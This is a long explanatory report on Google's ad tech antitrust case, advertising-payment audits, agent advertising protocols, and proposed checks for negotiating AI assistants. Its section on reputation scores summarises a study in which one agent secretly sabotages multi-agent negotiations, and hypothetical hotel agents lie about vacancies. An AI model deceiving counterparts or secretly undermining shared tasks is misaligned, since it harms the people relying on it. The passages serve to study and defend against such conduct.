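In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) lists First Look, Last Look and the pricing rules among the policies that strengthened Google's monopoly. The court judged Google's strategy as a whole, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, so the ruling does not mean each policy would have been illegal by itself.

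Other programs have come before the courts mainly as allegations. A group of states led by Texas described a secret one called Project Bernanke. For example, two advertisers using Google's buying tool might bid $6 and $5 when the best outside bid is $3. The states alleged that Google charged the winner $5 but removed the $5 bid from the publisher's auction, so the publisher received only $3. Google allegedly used the $2 difference to raise other bids and win auctions its customers would have lost. A publisher that knew this could have protected itself with a $5 minimum. The Verge's *Google ad tech antitrust suit moves forward* reports that in 2022 a federal judge let the Bernanke claims proceed and dismissed others about collusion with Facebook. Google denies wrongdoing.

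Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025) reports that 15 states may take claims of deceptive trade practices to a jury. These claims are relevant to hidden auction rules in general because an auctioneer can deceive its bidders without having a monopoly. The judge postponed the trial in July 2025, according to Law360's *The State Of Texas, et al V Google, LLC*.

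A complaint by OpenX (2025), a rival exchange, also alleges that Google varied its own cut from one auction to the next to help AdX win. It further alleges that Project Poirot was meant to "crush" header bidding, and that Google exempted AdX from it even though AdX was adjusting its own minimum prices. Poirot lowered the bids that a Google buying tool sent to exchanges where it estimated that advertisers who bid honestly were overpaying. This can help advertisers, as the $3 bid shows, but if OpenX is right, Google didn't give them the same protection on its own exchange.

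### The remedies ruling

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX, and publish the code that picks the winner in DFP, its ad server for publishers. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused both requests, along with a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". The remedies instead restrict Google's conduct, including a ban on First Look and Last Look, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026).

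Google must also connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work and promised that its main buying tool would not discriminate in its bidding. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the government had asked for 15.

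None of this was in force by early October. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that both sides filed a 41-page draft judgment on October 2 that still contained rival wording in many places. The government wanted AdX open to rivals within six months and Google wanted 12, with up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. They also disagreed about the monitor's powers. The judge had not signed the draft as of October 6.

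Critics doubt that rules of conduct can work on a company that profits from bending them. Montoya cites evidence that Google replaced a policy its customers disliked with another that had a similar effect. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion over the same conduct, took the view that only selling part of the business would fix it. A sale would remove the motive for favoring AdX, which no monitor can do. But it would be slow and disruptive, and a new owner could still hide the rules of its auctions.

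Public Knowledge's *How DOJ's Proposed Ad Tech Remedies* argued for publishing the auction code so that rivals could see and trust how it handled their bids. Published code would help, but outsiders would still have to trust that Google was running that code and feeding it every bid. A monitor with the full record could rerun a sample of auctions and compare the winners and prices. This seems like the stronger check if the judge allows the monitor enough access.

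The judgment applies only to display ads on ordinary websites and excludes search ads, mobile apps and streaming. So it almost certainly would not cover an auction in which hotels bid for a better place in an AI assistant's list of options.

### Where the money went

In 2016, the *Guardian* bought some of its own ad space to see how much of the money it would get back. In the worst cases, it received 30 pence of every pound it spent.

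ISBA, which represents British advertisers, then hired the accounting firm PwC to trace the money for a larger group. The study, published in 2020, covered 15 advertisers and 267 million ad views. PwC managed to match only 31 million of those views, or 12%, from the advertiser to the publisher, because companies recorded the same sale in different formats and often needed permission to share their data. A second study followed in 2023:

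| Share of advertisers' spending | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached publishers | 51% | 65% |
| Identified fees | 34% | 32% |
| Unexplained | 15% | 3% |

The unexplained money could include currency conversions, mismatched records and rebates as well as undisclosed fees, so it was not necessarily stolen. Identified fees barely changed between the studies, so most of the publishers' gain corresponds to the fall in unexplained money. Both studies covered large advertisers and well-known publishers that had agreed to take part, and the rest of the market is probably worse.

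In 2023, the Association of National Advertisers found that 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform in the United States paid for an ad that a person could see on a decent site. Fees took 29 cents, and the other 35 went on ads that were out of view, fraudulent, impossible to measure or on sites that exist mainly to show ads. A publisher can therefore receive most of the money while the advertiser gets much less than it paid for. By the association's 2024 benchmark, the 36 cents had risen to about 44.

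Purchases by assistants should be easier to audit because AP2's shared hash links each payment to its booking. But the mandates would not include a commission that the hotel later pays to the assistant's maker, so an auditor would need the maker's accounts to find it.

### AI agents that buy advertising

AI agents have started to buy ads themselves. More than 20 companies backed the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) at its launch in October 2025, according to *Yahoo, PubMatic, and Others Launch New Standard for Agentic Advertising* (Ostwal, 2025). AdCP lets agents find and buy ad space, prepare the ads and manage accounts, with MCP or A2A carrying the messages. A hotel's agent would use it to arrange a whole campaign with a newspaper's agent, rather than to bid on one ad view at a time. By May 2026, AdCP was in its third major version (AdCP, 2026).

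The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) builds on ads.txt to counter false identity. A publisher posts a file called adagents.json that names the agents allowed to sell its ad space, and an advertiser describes itself in brand.json. Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)* explains that agents can sign requests with HTTP Message Signatures, the method Visa uses for shopping agents. Approvals are sent as signed tokens so intermediary agents can't forge them. A repeated request doesn't cause a second charge.

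Version 3.1 also deals with companies that falsely claim to belong to a larger group. According to AdCP's *Release notes*, a brand can publish its own logo and colors without anyone's confirmation, but the brand and its parent company must each name the other before the parent's approvals or billing apply to the brand. A fraudster who copied a hotel chain's logo would therefore still be unable to bill ads to the chain.

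Signing is still partly voluntary. In the AdCP software for sellers, the automatic signature check is tied to a "signed-requests" feature that a seller may declare. A seller that declares the feature without setting up the check gets an error, but a seller can leave out both. The history of ads.cert suggests that many will if buyers don't object. Signing makes more economic sense in AdCP than it did in ads.cert, because one signature can cover a $6,000 campaign instead of a single ad view worth less than a cent.

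The IAB Tech Lab's Agentic RTB Framework, released in draft in November 2025, lets a company's agent run on an exchange's servers and propose changes to bid requests and bids. Running there makes the agent fast enough for real-time auctions. In January 2026, the organization set out a plan to extend its existing standards to agents, and it has since added a registry of agents. Under the framework, the exchange still decides which proposed changes to accept and who wins, so bidders depend on it about as much as before.

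| Earlier fault | What the agent standards offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A seller poses as a well-known site | Lists of authorized agents, a registry and optional signatures | An authorized agent can misdescribe the pages it sells |
| An exchange hides its rules | AdCP allows a direct purchase at an agreed price, with no auction | Bidders in an auction still can't see the other bids |
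| Intermediaries hide their fees | Signed approvals show what the buyer agreed to | A signature doesn't show how much an intermediary keeps |
| Nobody sees the ads | AdCP agents can track delivery | The seller's own systems may supply the figures |

Suppose the hotel's agent buys a million views from the newspaper's authorized agent for $6,000, and both sign the order. If bots account for a fifth of the views, the hotel has wasted $1,200, even though every signature is valid. To find out, the hotel would have to pay a measurement company that doesn't work for the newspaper. It would also have to hold back part of the price until that company reported.

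## Rules and checks proposed for negotiating assistants

A guest won't hire an inspector for a $555 hotel booking the way an advertiser can hire a company to count its ads. Most proposals for negotiating assistants therefore assign the checking to someone else, such as the assistant's maker, the hotel, a payment company, an insurer or a regulator.

### Disclosing that the caller is an AI

The simplest proposal is to require an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. This would mostly help a guest who negotiates with the hotel herself. If she knows that "I can't go below $185" comes from the hotel's software, she is less likely to take it as an honest statement from a clerk.

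Some laws already require AI agents to disclose that they are AI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, and its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to label an agent if knowing that it is an AI might affect people's decisions. Since 2019, California has forbidden sellers to pass a bot off as human to get people to buy something. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI. The EU rule seems to cover an assistant that telephones a hotel clerk, but neither it nor the California law covers messages between two programs.

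Disclosure between programs takes one extra field in a message, and a hotel could refuse agents that leave it blank. The main drawback is that disclosure weakens the guest's bargaining position. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers use data about each customer to set her price. The Personal Agent Protocol limits this harm by letting an assistant ask about rates before the guest signs in. The name of the assistant's maker may also hint at the guest's wealth, if people who pay for an expensive assistant tend to be richer.

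A dishonest business can leave the label off. But a missing label is much easier to prove than a lie about vacant rooms, because an investigator only has to send the hotel's agent a few messages.

The CMA also expects disclosure to the assistant's own user. For example, a service whose AI agent finds the cheapest deals matching a customer's preferences should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. If an assistant had compared only three hotels, two of which pay its maker, it would have to tell the guest, which would give her a reason to ask for more offers.

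### Certificates and registries

Banks have to follow "know your customer" rules, and some companies now talk of "know your agent". A registry would check the company behind an agent before listing the agent, and a certifier might also test it. In the hotel example, these checks could catch the swindler whose fake hotel has a valid Agent Card, if somebody checked that there was a hotel at the address. They would do little about a real hotel that gives guests rooms above a bar.

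A registry can punish an agent only by removing it. Removal matters if card networks, wallets or shopping platforms refuse to deal with unlisted agents, so enforcement would depend on them.

Checking and testing an agent costs smaller companies more per booking. If it cost $50,000 a year, a company with 10 million bookings would pay half a cent for each, while one with 1,000 bookings would pay $50. Charging by the number of bookings would remove most of this difference.

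Testing is the weaker half of the proposal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that there is no rigorous, standardized way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they show uncertainty. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. A certificate also goes out of date when the company switches to a new model.

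A registry could retest agents without warning by sending them to shop at test stores. Published scores would be valuable because participants in Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker model. Until shared tests exist, a certificate is better evidence of who runs an agent than of how well it behaves.

### Reputation scores

Besides looking up a hotel's identity in a registry, an assistant can check its reputation score, which summarizes how it has treated people. One of the simplest ways to calculate a score is the *beta reputation rule*, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. If a hotel has kept *r* promises and broken *s*, its score is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is the probability that it will keep its next promise, if one thought every level of honesty equally likely before seeing any evidence.

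| Hotel's record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 kept | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 8 kept, 2 broken | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| 2 kept, 8 broken | 3/12 | 0.25 |
| 98 kept | 99/100 | 0.99 |

An assistant can use the score to decide whether to rely on a promise. In the earlier example, relying on the hotel's promise to hold a room gained the guest $45 if the hotel kept its word and $5 if it didn't, while booking the rival gained her $20. If the hotel's score is p, relying on the hold gains 5 + 40p dollars on average, which is more than $20 when p is above 0.375. The assistant should therefore trust the hotel that scores 0.75 and avoid the one that scores 0.25.

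Under the plain rule, a hotel with 98 kept promises can break one and still score 0.98. Many versions therefore shrink the old counts, for instance by multiplying them by 0.9 before adding each new result. A perfect record then levels off at the equivalent of ten kept promises, which gives a score of 11/12, or 0.92. One broken promise lowers that to 10/12, or 0.83, a larger drop than under the plain rule.

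Hotels can cheat under either version. Any hotel with a score below 0.5 can raise it by registering again as a newcomer. The hotel with two kept promises and eight broken ones could instead buy 18 fake positive ratings and raise its score from 0.25 to 0.70. A platform can make both tricks expensive by tying scores to a registry and accepting ratings only from guests who paid for a stay. It can't do much about claims guests can't check, such as "only one room left".

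An accurate score also does no good if the assistant ignores it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each project the agents rated each other, and these ratings were all they remembered from earlier projects. The main results come from two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

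The agents soon identified the saboteur. With the beta rule, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments in the main setting. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Grok's agents agreed on 45.5% of projects with beta scores and 41.5% without scores. Every project had a deal that suited all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

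The agents' notes help explain the failures. Some agents trusted the proposer but held out for better terms. Others expected the saboteur to reject a proposal and concluded that their own votes no longer mattered. In either case, a rejection from one honest agent, added to the saboteur's, was enough to block the deal.

In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, Grok's agents agreed on 35.5% of projects when they had only the beta scores, and on 66% when they also had instructions for using them. The instructions made no significant difference to Gemini's agents. Random scores with the same instructions did not produce a significant gain for either model, so the information in the scores mattered too.

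The saboteur's average beta score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about the same as a newcomer's, because agents reported much less bad evidence about it than good evidence about the others. An assistant that avoided only hotels scoring well below 0.5 would not have avoided the saboteur. The experiment's conditions also suit reputation scores better than the open web does, since the same five agents met 20 times and could not change their names. For a hotel booking, it seems safer to enforce the 0.375 cutoff in ordinary code than to show a model the score and rely on it to draw the right conclusion.

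### Logs that show tampering

Scores depend on knowing who broke a promise. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the hotel's agent promises to hold a room, then sells it to someone else. If the hotel later changes the first entry to "we will try to hold the room", that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the second. The hotel could recalculate every later hash, so it also has to regularly send the latest one to an outsider. After that, it can't rewrite earlier entries without being caught.

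Such a log would settle whether the hotel promised the hold. If the booking system also wrote to it, an auditor could check the hotel's claims about vacancies. The log would not catch a false entry that the hotel made at the time, because the hashes only reveal later changes to entries.

Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a US proposal to study logs that trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who gave it permission. Such logs would be useful when an assistant hires a travel agent that then hires another agent.

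If the log of each negotiation takes 50 kilobytes, a million logs fill 50 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Auditors cost much more, so they would have to check samples and follow up complaints. A legal presumption that a company without a log is in the wrong could help auditors by giving companies a reason to keep logs, even when they expect the logs to be embarrassing.

Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs, because the log of a hotel negotiation may contain the guest's spending limit, her companions' names and the reason for her trip. But companies can encrypt the messages, share only the hashes, and decrypt the messages for a dispute or an audit. When the time for disputes has passed, they can delete the text and keep the hashes, so the hash chain still works.

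### Asking the user to confirm

Another proposal is to require the user's approval for any purchase above a threshold. Her wallet or bank could enforce it by refusing to pay more than, say, $300 until she confirms. This would probably prevent a $900 booking, and it would prevent a booking for May instead of March if she read the date. It would not stop the hotel from charging her the full $600 after lying about vacancies, since nothing on the screen would look wrong.

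The usual worry is that people approve whatever appears. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that users sometimes tune out repeated requests when a task requires dozens of actions. Studies of older software have measured how often people ignore such prompts. *Android Permissions* (Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people clicked past 70% of the Chrome browser's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers' users and settings differed in several ways, so the design of the warnings doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to doubt that people ignore every warning equally.

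Users will probably review approval requests more carefully if they are rare. If an assistant makes 20 purchases a month and two of them cost more than $300, a $300 approval threshold produces two requests instead of 20. Like a spending cap, the threshold should also apply to a running total.

Anthropic's coding product lets users review and edit a whole plan before the agent starts. The guest could similarly approve the dates, neighborhood and cancellation terms before her flight. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to pause when instructions are ambiguous. It found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. That is encouraging, but an agent that is confident but has confused March with May won't ask, so the threshold has to work whether or not the agent is uncertain.

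Waiting for approval also risks losing the room. If the guest is on a plane, her assistant could book the room with free cancellation and ask her to confirm when she lands. She would pay a little more, but she would not lose $555 to a mistake in the dates.

The hotel also needs human checks. The CMA says businesses should have people actively checking an agent's decisions. In its examples, someone with suitable experience regularly reviews the agent's conversations. No manager can read thousands of them, but the examples don't rule out reviewing only a sample.

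### Insurance

Insurance pays the guest when other checks fail. It doesn't catch problems itself, but it gives the insurer a reason to demand those checks. An insurer could refuse to cover an assistant that has no spending cap, or charge more if its maker keeps no logs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, sells businesses cover for AI agents alongside audits against its own standard.

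At the earlier example's rate of one $200 mistake per 1,000 bookings, a provider with a million bookings a year should expect to lose about $200,000 annually. If the mistakes are independent, the total will nearly always fall within about $13,000 of that, so an insurer could charge little more than the average annual loss.

Copies of one assistant make the same mistakes, so an update that confused months could spoil 20,000 bookings in a week and cost $4 million, 20 times what the insurer expected for the year. Some insurers have been trying to avoid such risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

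An insurer can limit its exposure by capping what it pays for any single fault and passing part of the risk to other insurers. It can also make the provider bear the first part of every loss, so that the provider still has a reason to fix the fault. With a low cap, however, the guest's protection would run out when a single fault affected thousands of people at once. Insurance can't settle whether the provider or its users would be liable for the rest.

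### What official bodies had done by December 2026

Official bodies have mostly explained how existing law applies to AI agents. Few, if any, have made binding rules specifically for assistants that negotiate.

Britain has gone furthest in setting rules for these assistants. Under guidance the Competition and Markets Authority published in March, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For example, a hotel whose agent invented a shortage of rooms could not blame the software company. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

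The CMA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from March, emphasized that regulation should help innovation. By the autumn, people were using personal AI agents such as Muse, and DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from October 30, introduced a joint statement on how existing law applies to them. On November 16, the four regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect from firms launching these agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open".

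A week later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It sets expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as for financial firms. The FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

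British consumer law may fit less well when the guest uses her own assistant. *Custobots and consumer law*, by the law firm Linklaters, asks whether present rules would be enough in markets where customers' and merchants' agents deal freely with each other. The test for misleading practices is how an average consumer would react. If the hotel's false claim reached only the guest's assistant, a court would have to decide whether to consider what the assistant would have believed or what the guest would have believed.

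In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that businesses using AI agents remain responsible when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He was stating his position, not creating a new rule.

It is less clear how Ferguson would treat the company that makes the agent. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that two years earlier Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. The two positions are compatible. If both hold, the hotel would be responsible for its agent's lie, but the company that supplied the model might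 not be.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical guidance but can't compel anyone to follow it. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, NIST has promised voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, work to remove barriers between protocols, and research on agents' identity. It also plans security tests that would help consumers compare agents, which could supply some of what certifiers lack. The initiative's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so it is not a neutral arbiter for other countries.

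The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards would need to change. NIST drew on the replies in a series of posts that autumn. In one, NIST warned that many of the problems have plagued identity systems for decades, and that developers in a hurry risk going back to outdated security practices. Another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth (2026), followed on October 27. This work covers who an agent is and what it may do, so it would not help with a lie about vacant rooms.

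The European Commission has no specific rules for shopping assistants either. Apart from the AI Act's disclosure rule, the most relevant measure is the Digital Fairness Act, an update of consumer law that the Commission had planned to propose in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to approve the proposal, which usually takes a year or more.

### Who writes the standards

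While governments consult, companies are writing the rules that agents follow in practice. Two bodies host most of them.

The Linux Foundation hosts A2A, and its Agentic AI Foundation manages MCP, which Anthropic donated so that it would belong to a wider community. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba donated more of their agent technology to it, according to Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation*. The FIDO Alliance, whose members include Google, Apple, Amazon, Visa and Mastercard, hosts AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

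Giving a protocol to a foundation stops its inventor from suddenly changing the terms or charging rivals to use it. The work still depends on engineers whom large companies pay to attend meetings. A consumer group can comment on a draft but can rarely afford to send somebody to those meetings for two years.

Rivals also have good reason to cooperate, because an assistant that can't talk to most shops is of little use. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that competing AI companies were writing agent protocols together. But they don't all join the same efforts. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the Personal Agent Protocol when it launched in October, although Bret Taylor, who leads the protocol, also chairs OpenAI.

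A standard can be published and still go unused. Experts quoted in *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準* (葉, 2026) advise companies to check how far big suppliers such as Salesforce and ServiceNow really support a new standard before adopting it. This is sensible for each company, but it also means that a few large suppliers largely decide which standards survive.

### Industry standards or public rules first

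Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance argues in his World Economic Forum article that the industry should agree on open standards before fraud forces it to. He points to American payment cards, which relied on easily copied magnetic stripes long after other countries had moved to chips. He writes that US card fraud had topped $16 billion by 2014, although that appears to be the worldwide total, of which the United States had about half. He wants standards bodies to lead the work, with governments as partners.

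The protocols are changing quickly, which favors his approach. AP2 replaced its Intent and Cart Mandates about seven months after launch, and the Personal Agent Protocol went from first draft to version 1.0 in five weeks. A law requiring Intent Mandates would have been out of date before most shops could comply.

Loosemore, who writes about digital government, takes the opposite view. He argues that if the British government waits for agents to arrive, big technology companies will shape the norms to suit themselves. His main concern is public services, where someone can lose a benefit through a mistake and a card refund won't make up for it. He doesn't want the rules for dealing with a tax office to develop from rules for online shopping.

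Card fraud is a weak example for the industry's side, since American banks and shops put off paying for a proven standard that was already available. The advertising industry did much the same with signed bid requests. Technical standards also leave some questions out. AP2, for example, doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence, and its backers have little reason to volunteer for either cost.

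A law could require a company to keep proof of the user's limit for 18 months but leave the format to engineers, who could change it whenever they found a better one. The law would need updating much less often, and companies could not wait for losses to mount before complying. This division works less well for smaller firms, which may not know whether a particular format satisfies the law until a regulator tells them. Official guidance could list some formats that do.

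### When identity checks shut out rivals

A shop that can recognize every assistant can also refuse the ones it doesn't want. *‘Dogs and Cats Living Together’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has its own assistant, shut out Meta's shopping agent in September. Similarly, if card networks accepted only agents listed in a registry, its operator could delay a competitor's application or set a fee that only large companies could afford.

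Shops have legitimate reasons to turn agents away. Some agents commit fraud, and others send so many requests that they slow a site down. A shop may also not want to pay for customer service when an assistant it never approved orders the wrong thing. Without identity checks, a shop would have to block all automated visitors or none, which would be worse for well-behaved newcomers.

European banking rules are one model for combining identity checks with a right of access. Under the 2015 Payment Services Directive, a licensed company may view a customer's bank account or start a payment from it if she agrees, even if the company competes with her bank. The company must identify itself to the bank with a certificate. The bank may refuse access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

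A similar rule for assistants would let Amazon block an agent for fraud, but not block Muse just because it belongs to Meta. The rule would be too heavy a burden for a small hotel, which has no market power and may have nobody to handle a dispute about access. It could apply only to the largest platforms and to any registries that payment companies rely on. Those registries would also need published criteria, fees that small companies can afford, and appeals heard by somebody who doesn't sell an assistant.
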